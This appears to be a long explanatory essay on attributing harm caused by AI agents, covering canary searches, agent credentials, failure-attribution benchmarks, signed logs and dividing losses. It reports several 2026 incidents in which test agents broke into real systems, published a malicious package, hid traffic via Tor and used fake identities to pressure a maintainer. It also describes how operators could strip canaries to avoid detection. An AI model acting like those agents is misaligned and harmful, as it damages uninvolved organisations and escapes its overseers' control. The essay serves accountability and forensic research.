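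The airline's log records the requests, their times, the network address they came from and any account the agent used. The address probably belongs to a machine that the travel agency rents from a cloud company. The agent's software runs on that machine and exchanges text with a model provider. The airline can't see this exchange, so it doesn't know which provider's model the agent uses, or which of that provider's customers is running the agent.

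The model provider has the other half of the evidence. For each call to the model, it can record the text, the time, a session number and the customer's account, but not what the agent's software then sent to the airline. The software may also rewrite a web page before passing it to the model, so the provider's copy may not match the airline's original.

Joining the two halves requires a feature that appears in both, and time alone is rarely enough. Suppose the provider had 20,000 sessions running in the minute when the server failed, and 40 of them mentioned the airline (both numbers are invented). Most of the 40 would be people planning holidays, but a canary that appeared in both halves could narrow them to one. Even to find the 40, the provider would have had to search its customers' private sessions, and the airline would first have had to guess which provider to ask.

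Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that human attackers create the same difficulty, since a fraud investigator also has to combine records from banks, phone companies and websites. With agents, the investigator can also ask the model provider, whose records are unusually informative because they can show what the agent read and wrote at each step. Chocron and colleagues' proposal depends on these records, so it doesn't cover agents whose operators run the model on their own machines.

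### Comparison with human cyberattacks

Governments and security firms were trying to attribute cyberattacks long before AI agents could carry them out. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2015) divide the work into three levels. At the tactical level, analysts establish how the attack worked technically. At the operational level, they ask what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker could have mounted it. At the strategic level, they ask who was responsible and why.

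The tactical work differs least between tracing an agent and tracing a person. Agents use the same networks, accounts and services as people and, as Chocron and colleagues point out, leave many of the same kinds of metadata.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists some signs of an AI-driven attack: many actions in parallel, repeated actions, invented details in the logs, and routes that a person would be unlikely to take. These signs help investigators distinguish an agent from a human intruder, but they do little to identify who runs the agent, because many operators build agents on the same few models.

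The strategic level changes most. Investigators of a human attack can ask who would want to harm the victim, because a person usually chose the target for a reason. An agent may choose the target itself, partway through a task that has nothing to do with the victim. Hugging Face's chief science officer, Thomas Wolf, said the intruder had browsed cybersecurity datasets and had not looked for anything a human attacker could sell, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CBS News that nobody had thought of the real operator because people who hear of a cyberattack think of nation states and hacker groups, and "we don't think about a company like OpenAI" (quoted in Tuquero, 2026, *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*).

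A human attacker also knows what he has done. He may boast about it, quarrel with an accomplice or try to sell what he stole, all of which can help investigators. If an agent exceeds its instructions, its operator may not know that an attack took place. Investigators then have no plan to intercept and no culprit for an informant to name, and the operator's denial may be sincere.

### How Hugging Face and OpenAI made the connection

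The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. For the next week, each company had information the other needed.

| Date in July 2026 | What Hugging Face knew | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | An intruder was in its systems | Nothing about the intrusion |
| 16 | An autonomous agent was responsible; model and operator unknown | Hugging Face had suffered an attack, once the disclosure was out |
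| 17 | OpenAI, a customer, was asking about its data | It might be among those affected |
| 19 | No known change | Its agents had attacked its own internal systems |
| 20 | OpenAI's agents had probably been the intruder | The same |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly confirmed its role | The same |

Hugging Face had ample technical evidence. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces part of the company's later forensic account, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these actions from the agent's logs on an outside code sandbox and matched them to its own platform logs. The account starts two days before the compromise because the attack first passed through other parties' systems.

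Hugging Face could not tell from any of this whom to contact. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company did not know whether the agents ran on a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or on a freely downloadable one. If the model was downloadable, there might be no provider with logs to search. The company had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

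OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, dates this contact to 16 July. The two companies were therefore in touch about the attack at least three days before either knew that OpenAI's agents had carried it out.

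On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on internal accounts. OpenAI's agents were attacking the company's own infrastructure, though OpenAI says these attacks played no part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the evaluation that afternoon, when they still had no sign of a link to Hugging Face. They also examined an account at an outside storage service where the agents had been leaving files, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files.

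OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because an intruder had stolen them. It said its own investigation had also turned up the same storage account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's internal package server, which had failed on 4 July.

The shared credentials were strong evidence, since few parties would have held the same stolen passwords. But the credentials alone did not show that OpenAI's agents were the thieves, because OpenAI could have been another victim of the same intruder. OpenAI could rule that out because it had records of its agents' sessions.

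Hugging Face had a hostname with OpenAI's name on it, although OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face's investigators found it or what they made of it. They could reasonably have thought that the intruder had only passed through OpenAI, as it had passed through other companies. Chocron and colleagues correctly write that the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard mechanism for identifying OpenAI, but Hugging Face had more evidence than their account suggests. An earlier phone call about the hostname might have saved some days.

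Unnamed people familiar with the investigation, cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, said OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and alerted the FBI, and OpenAI's own dates match their account. OpenAI had the relevant session records throughout but didn't search them for this purpose until a different set of agents set off an alarm. If those agents had not done so, or if Hugging Face had not recorded which credentials it lost, the two investigations might have continued separately for much longer.

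Even after OpenAI was identified as the operator, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The article also reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

### Delays in telling the victims

Hugging Face knew that something had happened, but in other cases that summer the victims first learned of the intrusion from the organisation whose agent had committed it.

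| Case | Date of act | Operator knew | Victim told | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | OpenAI |
| Three organisations reached by Anthropic's models | From April | 24 July | 27 July, for the two it could reach | Anthropic |
| UK AI Security Institute tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | | The institute, for the incident as a whole |

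The Medicare case had the longest documented wait. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get what it was looking for from another Australian agency, the agent broke into a public statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the Medicare health insurance scheme. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament put the breach in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the chronology from those documents. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) also says June. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) says 18 July, which seems to be a slip.

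Nobody seems to have known about the breach for the first eight weeks. OpenAI then found it in a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and its security team had documented it by 12 August. Because OpenAI had run the agent itself, it could identify the operator from that point, but it took another 29 days to tell the victim.

OpenAI then emailed the notice to a mailbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. It arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, and staff found it about 36 hours later in a daily sweep. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, conceded that the agency could manage the inbox better and said the inbox attracts hoaxes. The news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after the email arrived. According to KBIA, the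 government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September.

Even then, the agent's purpose was partly guesswork. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he assumed there were commercial reasons for the research into medicine spending. OpenAI called the work an internal evaluation and said its models had been trying to look up answers. Both could be true, but only OpenAI has the records that would show why it set the task.

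Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company, which develops the Claude models, began reviewing records of 141,006 test runs on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. By the next day it had found six runs in which a model had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest of these runs took place in April. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

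The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not detected anything. In one of the incidents, a model had published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour, but the people affected still did not know who was behind the attack. The evaluation also involved an outside partner, Irregular, so a victim who had traced the attack would then have had to find out which of the two companies was responsible for the misconfiguration.

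The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was the fastest to notice its own incident. It was testing several companies' models on a simulated network and had deliberately given them internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

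The maintainer refused the code, but the people he could see were invented. The agent had also routed traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. But the data leaving through Tor alerted AISI's security team, which stopped the runs within an hour. AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, before publishing its report and has contacted other affected parties, but it gives no dates.

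AISI's case also shows that a model's maker may not be the organisation running the agent. A victim who somehow recognised Mythos 5 would naturally have approached Anthropic, which had built the model but was not running the test. Anthropic's records might have led to AISI's account, but the maintainer could not have made that connection without Anthropic's help.

The victims have mostly reported losing time and work. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because its staff could not tell scattered pieces of test code from real malware, according to the page for SANS's security training course *SEC536*. Services Australia closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. The most serious of Anthropic's incidents exposed several hundred rows of production data, while AISI found no resulting harm. Neither Hugging Face's first disclosure nor Anthropic's post gives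 a monetary figure for the damage, so a victim that wanted compensation would have to calculate one.

### From an account to a government

In all four cases, the operator was an organisation that develops or tests AI models and had no evident wish to harm the victim. By contrast, people set out to do harm in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 as GTG-1002. Chocron and colleagues describe it as the work of a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly thirty targets.

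In this case, the model provider was well placed to find the operator. Claude Code uses a model hosted by Anthropic, so the attackers' instructions passed through Anthropic's systems and were tied to customer accounts. Anthropic could trace suspicious sessions to their targets without waiting for thirty organisations to notice the attack and guess which provider to contact.

To trace an account to a government, the provider has to connect the account to a person or group, which is difficult if the registration details are false, and then connect that person or group to the state. The second step usually relies on circumstantial evidence, such as targets that would interest a particular government, activity during its office hours, or servers that match those of an earlier campaign. But a criminal gang that sells secrets could choose the same targets, and a competent attacker can imitate another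 group's habits. The provider's logs may therefore be excellent evidence of what the group did without showing who employed it.

Outsiders also struggle to check such a claim, because the provider holds the logs and has good reasons to keep customers' sessions private. The provider can publish technical indicators, such as network addresses and fragments of malicious code, which targets and other security firms can compare with their own records. Without these indicators, readers must rely on the provider's judgement. A sceptic can therefore accept that Anthropic found the right accounts and still doubt that a state was behind them. Chocron and colleagues use the word "suspected", which seems about right for such a claim.

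Rid and Buchanan's strategic-level methods work better here than they did in the Hugging Face case, where nobody at OpenAI had chosen the target. If people chose the thirty targets, the choice is evidence about those people.

Attackers can also limit what any one provider sees by using models from several companies. Chocron and colleagues mention a lone operator who combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies. Each provider would have had records of only the part that ran on its own model.

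### Are agents harder to trace than people?

There is a fair case that agents are hard to trace to the organisations that run them. Hugging Face described many thousands of actions spread across many sandboxes, temporary computing environments that may be gone before anyone can examine them. AISI's agent created false identities as it needed them. An operator also can't come forward if it doesn't know what its agent did.

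Chocron and colleagues disagree with at least part of this, arguing that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people and that existing methods are good enough for any single incident. They call the problem "throughput, not feasibility". Each incident needs its own investigation across several organisations, with separate records and permissions, and agents may cause incidents faster than investigators can work through them.

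Chocron and colleagues give indirect evidence for the coming shortage of investigators. They cite the public catalogue of software flaws, where submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. The American agency that adds details to the entries processed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, and still fell further behind. They also cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40 per cent of business applications will include agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5 per cent in 2025. The catalogue shows how volume can overwhelm a competent institution, and the forecast suggests that there will be many more agents. Neither counts the harmful incidents that investigators failed to trace. Chocron and colleagues are proposing a faster method of tracing, so they have some interest in describing the shortage as the main problem.

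The cases of 2026 support the claim that tracing an agent to the organisation that runs it is feasible. Agents that run on a hosted model can leave a fuller record than a human attacker does, because the provider may have the text of every step. OpenAI found the Medicare breach among billions of runs, weeks after it happened. Anthropic needed about a day to find three incidents in its records.

Investigators' time explains less of the delay than one would expect from their argument. Hugging Face had good records of its agents' actions and used AI to speed up the work. It first tried commercial models, but they refused to read the logs because these contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. None of this gave it access to OpenAI's session records. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had finished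 the hard part by 12 August, and it caused most of the remaining delay. The organisations in Anthropic's incidents had not opened an investigation, so a shortage of investigators can hardly have caused the delay there.

Agents therefore seem to leave no less evidence, but they are harder for the victim to trace alone. Tracing depends heavily on whether the operator keeps records, searches them and reports what it finds. These operators did all three, though some did so late. A small firm that rents its agent from a software company may keep no useful logs, and a fraudster running a model on his own computer has good reason to delete them. Such incidents are also less likely to become public, so the known cases probably make tracing look easier than it is.

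## Records and tests that identify the responsible agent

In the 2026 cases, the operators identified their agents largely by searching their own records, and the victims had to wait for them to do so. Other tools could make an investigation less dependent on the operator. A credential ties an action to an agent and its operator when the agent acts. A canary lets an outsider ask a model provider to find one session among millions. When several agents worked on the same task, automated methods can read or re-run the record to find which of them went wrong.

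### Identifiers and delegated credentials

The manufacturer's three agents with payment rights share one login, so the bank's record of the lost $300,000 doesn't show which of them made the payment. It would if each agent had its own credential. Each credential would contain the agent's identifier, the operator's name, the actions allowed, an expiry date and the issuer's digital signature. For example, the purchasing agent's credential might identify it as agent 2, run by the manufacturer, and allow it to pay listed suppliers up to $50,000 at a time until 31 December.

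The agent's software holds a private key, which is a long secret number, and the bank holds the matching public key. The software uses the private key to compute a signature from the payment request, and the bank uses the public key to check that the signature belongs to that exact request. If anyone alters the amount on the way, the check fails. The bank also checks the issuer's signature, the permissions in the credential, and whether the issuer has revoked the credential. If the permissions had included a $50,000 limit, the bank would have refused the lost payment. Without a limit, the bank would have paid but kept a signed request from agent 2.

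A delegated credential also records who passed authority to whom. The finance department might authorise an orchestrator to pay suppliers, and the orchestrator might authorise agent 2 to pay only one of them. The bank could then follow the signatures from the payment back to the department, even though no person dealt with agent 2.

The manufacturer can issue credentials to its own agents, as it issues logins to its staff, because the bank already knows the manufacturer. An airline that receives requests from a stranger's agent needs a credential from an issuer it trusts, such as a public registry that has checked who the operator is. The credential is only as reliable as that check. If the registry accepts a shell company as the operator, the airline learns the company's name but not who controls it.

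A valid signature shows that somebody used agent 2's key. It doesn't rule out a thief who copied the key or a clerk who borrowed it, and it doesn't explain the choice of supplier. Agents without credentials are a larger problem, because to exclude them the airline would have to block every visitor that couldn't identify itself, including people using ordinary browsers.

Adoption seems to have been low by late 2026. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by South and colleagues on authenticated delegation to agents, a 2026 proposal for registries of agents' identities on the Ethereum blockchain, and an Internet draft for an agent audit trail. These are designs, and citing them doesn't show that anyone uses them. Chocron and colleagues, writing after the attack on Hugging Face, say that victims, platforms and model providers still had no technical mechanism for linking an agent's behaviour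 to its operator. They say one advantage of their own method is that operators don't have to register in advance or identify themselves continuously. An identifier attached to every request would let any website build a history of what an operator's agents do.

### How a canary finds a session

The airline whose booking server crashed has no credential to read and doesn't know which model provider to ask. The canary protocol of Chocron and colleagues is meant for this situation. The protocol requires an authority in addition to the victim, the operator and the provider. This authority is an organisation whose requests the providers accept, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team.

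The authority places a distinctive signal where the agent will read it. If the travel agency's agent is still querying the airline, the airline's next reply could include the booking reference 7T4Q19. The agent's software passes the reply to the model, so the reference enters the provider's log. The authority sends every participating provider the reference and a short time window around the reply. Each provider searches the sessions active in that window for the reference. A provider that finds a match can look up the customer's account, then warn or suspend the customer or give the details to the authority under legal process. Other customers' text stays inside the provider.

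A random six-character code is unlikely to match by accident, because 26 letters and 10 digits allow 36 to the sixth power, or about 2.18 billion, possible codes. Suppose the window contains 2 million logged calls, each including one such code. The expected number of accidental matches is 2 million divided by 2.18 billion, or about 0.001. A single match is therefore strong evidence that the session read the airline's reply.

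Timing is a more serious difficulty, because the authority has to plant the canary in advance, somewhere the agent will read it. That is easy with an agent that answers messages or keeps returning to the same site. Otherwise the authority has to predict where the agent will go next, and it learns nothing if the agent never reads the canary.

The manufacturer can't plant a canary in a payment that has already gone out. However, Chocron and colleagues also count any long piece of the agent's input as a canary if it was unique among the sessions in the window, so the invoice itself might serve as one. A six-digit invoice number would be too weak by itself, because there are only a million of them and the same 2 million calls would produce about two accidental matches. Combining the number with the supplier's name and the amount would make accidental matches much less likely.

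Chocron and colleagues call an exact string of this kind a lexical canary. In their tests, a simple search recovered every reference code they had put into a conversation and every random identifier they had planted in a server's responses. But the code must reach the model, and an agent's software often cleans up or summarises a web page first. The visible codes in their plotted results still reached the model more than 60 per cent of the time when a language model did the summarising. Speech recognition can also garble a code that a voice agent hears over the phone.

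A semantic canary survives more of this processing because it consists of meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or the purpose and layout of a page. One such property can't identify anyone on its own, since many sessions have an angry caller, for instance. The authority therefore secretly draws several properties from a long list. In the tests on conversations, the list had 30 properties, which allows 142,506 different sets of five. The provider runs a classifier over each session and reports a match if it finds, for example, at least three of the five.

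Chocron and colleagues tested this on synthetic conversations, on stored web pages, and on an agent attempting purpose-built hacking exercises. The last column applies their false-match rates to the 20,000 sessions that were running in the invented example when the airline's server failed.

| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions matched | False matches among 20,000 sessions |
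|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 300 |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 720 |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 2,120 |

Tests with detection rates of 96 per cent can also match many innocent sessions. A stricter rule reduces these false matches. When the provider required six of nine properties in a conversation, it found 79 per cent of the marked sessions and wrongly matched 0.2 per cent of the others. If only one of 20,000 sessions is the right one, about 40 innocent sessions would also match, so any given match has about a 2 per cent chance of being correct. Investigators face the same base-rate problem with a burst of rapid requests.

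Chocron and colleagues rightly present the output as a ranked list for people to review. A second canary on another day would shorten the list, although customers who do similar work might well match both times by chance. The detection rates may also overstate how well the method works, because the marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the classifier more material.

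All these figures assume that the operator isn't trying to hide. Lexical canaries are unreliable when the operator is. Semantic canaries were more robust, but when the operator knew the full list of properties and tried to remove them, detection fell to 93.9 per cent for web pages, 71.4 per cent for the hacking exercises and 19.2 per cent for conversations. In related tests, such tampering also made the agent worse at its task, which gives an operator some reason not to try it.

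The protocol also requires that the model be hosted and that its provider keep logs tied to accounts, search them honestly, and not warn the customer. Chocron and colleagues exclude dishonest providers from their analysis. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both the provider and the operator, so anyone using the protocol would have been asking OpenAI to report on itself.

### Finding the fault among several agents

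Suppose the manufacturer now knows that its own system sent the money and that two agents handled the payment. The quoting agent looks up the supplier's account number, and the approving agent is supposed to compare that number with the invoice before releasing the money. On the night of the loss, the quoting agent gave the wrong number and the approving agent released the payment without checking it. Either failure alone would have been harmless, because a check would have caught the wrong number and an unchecked payment to the right number would still have reached the supplier.

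Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a language model can identify the agent responsible for a failure from the log. They collected 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents in a dataset called Who&When, and three experts marked the responsible agent and the step at which it went wrong. They then gave the logs to language models, which read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step.

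Scoring a judge requires a definition of the responsible agent. Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and they blame the earliest decisive mistake. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead blame a later agent if its job was to catch the error and it failed to, because the failure was still avoidable until then.

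Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the quoting agent is at fault for the manufacturer's payment because it acted first. An engineer looking for the source of the bad number needs this answer. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the approving agent is at fault because it missed the chance to recover, which is what an engineer needs to know when looking for the safeguard that failed. If two software firms supplied the agents, each firm could cite a published definition that clears its own product.

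Later work has raised the scores unevenly. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 much longer failures, averaging 156 steps. In one of them, an agent planning a trip read a nightly price as the total for two nights. The mistake remained after every later check, even though another agent corrected a separate error in the same budget. *ASCon* (2026) reports much higher accuracy for a specially trained model on different data.

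| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, original judges | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, with full records and re-runs | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| *LongRCA Bench*, best method | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| *ASCon*, on its own test data | 81.6% | 63.9% |

The rows can't be ranked against one another because they use different failures and definitions. On Who&When, the best published accuracy in identifying the step has risen to 52 per cent on the systems that an algorithm assembled and 28 per cent on the hand-built one, according to Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. *StepFinder* (2026) reports an improvement of over 200 per cent on the hand-built part, but accuracy there was low to begin with, as the best of Zhang and colleagues' original judges found only 8.8 per cent of the steps.

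A method can score well on some tests without any understanding of the failure. The customer-service agents that Naagarajan and Streif studied often fail by giving up, so a rule that always blamed the last step was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time on three of their test sets. Rules of this kind are right only 12 to 16 per cent of the time on Who&When, so the best published methods do seem to use information in the logs. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found another shortcut in a test whose designers had inserted the errors. A simple classifier that looked at one step's reasoning at a time found the faulty step in 95 to 100 per cent of runs from two of the systems, because the inserted text was easy to recognise.

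A judge can also name the right agent for the wrong reason. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that a judge running on GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8 per cent of the hand-built cases and the right step in 6.9 per cent. That may be enough for an engineer deciding where to start looking, but a software firm accused of losing $300,000 would rightly ask what its agent had done wrong.

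People find the task hard too. Two annotators who independently marked the same failure for *LongRCA Bench* agreed on the responsible agent 66.1 per cent of the time and on the exact step 40.3 per cent. Many failures may have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and found only 66 in which they could confirm that a step had made the goal unreachable. In most of the others, the agent simply stopped. The manufacturer's case is easier in this respect because someone or something definitely sent the money.

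Better records make the responsible agent easier to identify. Chen and colleagues recorded everything each agent received as well as what it produced. When they withheld the inputs and the description of the system, one method's accuracy fell from 66 to 54 per cent in identifying the responsible agent and from 30 to 17 per cent in identifying the step where the error occurred. If the manufacturer had only the agents' outputs, it would see the wrong account number but couldn't tell whether the quoting agent had invented it or copied it from a faulty supplier list.

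### Dividing the loss

Suppose the manufacturer has a perfect record of what both agents did. It can then apply what lawyers call the but-for test, checking whether the loss would have happened without each failure. The money would have reached the right supplier if one agent hadn't misquoted the number, and the payment would have stopped if the other had checked it properly. The test therefore identifies both agents as causes, but it doesn't determine how much of the loss belongs to each.

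The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the loss among the failures. To calculate it, an investigator adds the failures one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each one increases the loss. A failure's Shapley value is the average of its increases over all the orders.

| Order | Added by the misquote | Added by the skipped check |
|---|---|---|
| Misquote, then skipped check | $0 | $300,000 |
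| Skipped check, then misquote | $300,000 | $0 |
| Average | $150,000 | $150,000 |

If v(S) is the loss when only the failures in group S occur, the misquote's value is ½[v(misquote) − v(none)] + ½[v(both) − v(skipped check)], which is ½(0 − 0) + ½(300,000 − 0), or $150,000. With more contributors, the same calculation averages over more orders.

An equal split hides differences between cases, even though it looks fair. Suppose two agents had each independently ordered the wrong payment, either order would have been enough, and the bank paid only once. The but-for test would identify neither agent, because removing one order leaves the other. Each agent's Shapley value would still be $150,000, because whichever order is counted first adds the whole loss.

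The split also depends on whom one counts. The manufacturer never required a second signature on large payments, which would also have prevented the loss. If that is added as a third necessary failure, each failure accounts for $100,000 of the loss. A software firm that supplied both agents would then owe $200,000, but only $150,000 if one counts it as a single contributor alongside the manufacturer. The firm's lawyers would prefer the second method, though the facts are identical. One could also add the data company whose list had two similar names, or the bank that didn't query the payment.

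Both calculations also leave out what people could have known. In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose measuring a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm with that party's decisions minus the probability without them, and counting it only if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The standard is what a reasonably informed actor in that position should have anticipated, so a firm couldn't neglect its tests and then plead ignorance, which is a common source of plausible deniability.

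Foreseeability doesn't settle who is to blame either. Suppose the firm behind the quoting agent had warned the manufacturer in writing that about one account number in 200 would be wrong, and that somebody must check each one. The firm foresaw the loss, yet most people would put more of the blame on whoever ignored the warning. That judgement depends on what each party had undertaken to do, which neither the but-for test nor the Shapley value takes into account.

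### Signed records and replay

Audita, the system that Du and Chen propose, does take duties into account. It also addresses the reliability of the log, which the automated judges accept without checking. An ordinary debugging log doesn't prove who wrote an entry, when they wrote it, or whether somebody has since removed the entry before it. These gaps are acceptable when engineers are fixing bugs, but when money is at stake, a party can use any of them as a defence.

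With Audita, each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it is acting on. For example, the approving agent's payment order would cite the quoting agent's message with the account number. At regular intervals, the recorder computes a fingerprint of the latest batch of messages, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character, and links it to the previous fingerprint. The software vendor, the operator, the insurer and the regulator each keep a copy. If the operator later edits the record, it will no longer match the fingerprints the others hold.

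The system traces the citations back from the loss and discards any message that had no effect on it. It then looks for the smallest set of acts that would have to change to prevent the loss, and reruns the episode with those changes to confirm the answer. An agent's degree of responsibility is one divided by the size of that set, including any other facts that the analysis has to hold fixed. Both of the manufacturer's agents score 1, because correcting either one prevents the loss. With two independent orders, each agent scores ½, because both orders would have to change. The scores need not add up to 1 and aren't shares of the damages, but they distinguish these two cases, for which the Shapley value gives the same answer.

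Separately, Audita reports whether each agent broke a duty registered in advance. If the quoting agent accurately copied a wrong number from the supplier list, the report would show it as a cause that broke no duty. If the approving agent had a registered duty to check the invoice and didn't, the report would show it as a cause that broke its duty. Audita can also report that an agent broke a duty without affecting the outcome, which a judge that must name one culprit can't do.

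Du and Chen tested the system on teams of agents solving school mathematics problems, with errors deliberately introduced. The total gap between the responsibility a method reported and the correct values was 0.589 for a language-model judge, 0.223 for the Shapley value and 0.159 for the version of Audita that never sees the right answers. In 138 of the 145 failures, the agent that made the error shared responsibility with the agent that was supposed to combine the answers properly. The manufacturer's two agents may therefore be fairly typical, at least where somebody has assigned a duty to check.

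Du and Chen also simulated accidents in a factory, including 300 for which nobody was responsible. Audita identified no culprit in those 300, whereas the judges named one every time, even though "none" was an option. When Du and Chen forged entries in an unsigned copy of the record, the analysis identified an innocent party as the culprit in all 450 trials. The same forgeries did not change the verdict from the signed record. Deleting entries made Audita's answer less precise, but it flagged which entries were missing and who had written them.

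Du and Chen designed the system, most of the tests and the scoring, and the correct values come from the same theory of causation that Audita uses. A perfect score on the factory accidents therefore shows that the program applies the theory correctly, but not whether a court or an insurer would accept the theory. With the smallest model they tried, the Shapley value came closer to the correct answer than Audita did. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can re-run, a stripped-down Audita named the right agent 40.8 per cent of the time, compared with 41.3, 41.8 and 51.1 per cent for three judges using the same model.

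The manufacturer would soon have trouble meeting the assumptions. Exact replay requires a fixed copy of the model and settings that produce the same output every time. With a hosted model, investigators have to repeat the episode many times and compare how often the money goes astray, which is impossible once the provider withdraws the model. All influence between agents also has to pass through the recorded channel. When Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the coordination outside that channel, Audita missed some of the responsibility, although it didn't attribute the missing share to other agents.

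Keys have to stay secret too, and a dishonest participant with a valid key can still manoeuvre an innocent agent into becoming a real cause of the loss. In 600 simulated attempts to do so, Audita recorded the innocent agent as a cause but never as being in breach. That protection depends on the list of duties, so whoever writes the list before a loss has considerable influence over who is blamed for it. When Du and Chen kept the facts fixed and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of fault changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. If the manufacturer never wrote down that the approving agent must check the invoice, even a flawless record will not show the agent's failure to check it as a breach.

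### What complete records cost

A complete record of the purchasing agent's activity could contain supplier contracts, bank details and staff emails that the agent had read. The manufacturer may not want its software firm to keep these, and the suppliers never agreed to it. A canary search exposes less because the text stays with the provider, but a false match can still lead an investigator to an innocent customer's account. Chocron and colleagues want providers to accept requests only from authorised parties, log each request, and have people review a match before acting on it.

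Logs can grow quickly because many agents send the model the whole history of the task at every step. If each step adds the same amount of text, a run of 156 steps, the average in *LongRCA Bench*, produces about 78 times as much logged text when the log keeps every input in full as when it keeps each new piece once. Software can store only the new pieces and rebuild the inputs later, provided it also records whenever the agent shortened or rewrote its history. Companies will still want to delete old logs, but OpenAI documented the Medicare breach eight weeks after it happened, and a company with a 30-day limit would have deleted the relevant logs by then.

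When an operator runs a downloadable model on its own machines, the canary protocol doesn't work because there is no provider to query. Credentials still work if the bank requires them, and the operator can keep a signed record, but a fraudster will not present credentials or keep such a record. Legitimate companies also run their own models, often to keep customers' data private, so the lack of a provider's log is not a sign of guilt.

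For most agents today, the operator, the agent provider or the model provider holds the best evidence, and any of them may have caused the loss. A company can't secretly rewrite a record once its insurer holds the record's fingerprint, but sharing fingerprints doesn't oblige anyone to keep records. A software firm that expects disputes may reasonably conclude that a detailed log will hurt it about as often as it helps, and switch the log off, unless its customers, its insurer or a court can make a missing log cost it more than an embarrassing one.

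## Market crashes and price rises without a provable culprit

Stock and futures exchanges keep a nearly complete record of trading, which the manufacturer lacks for its own case. They log the time and account for each order, and software has placed a large share of orders for decades. Investigators can sometimes use these records to explain a sudden loss, but in other cases they have known nearly everything about who traded and still disagreed about who, if anyone, caused it.

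### One large order on 6 May 2010

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of the loss over the next fifteen. No economic news explained the fall. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2.46 p.m., at one cent at 2.49, and at $39.51 by 2.50.

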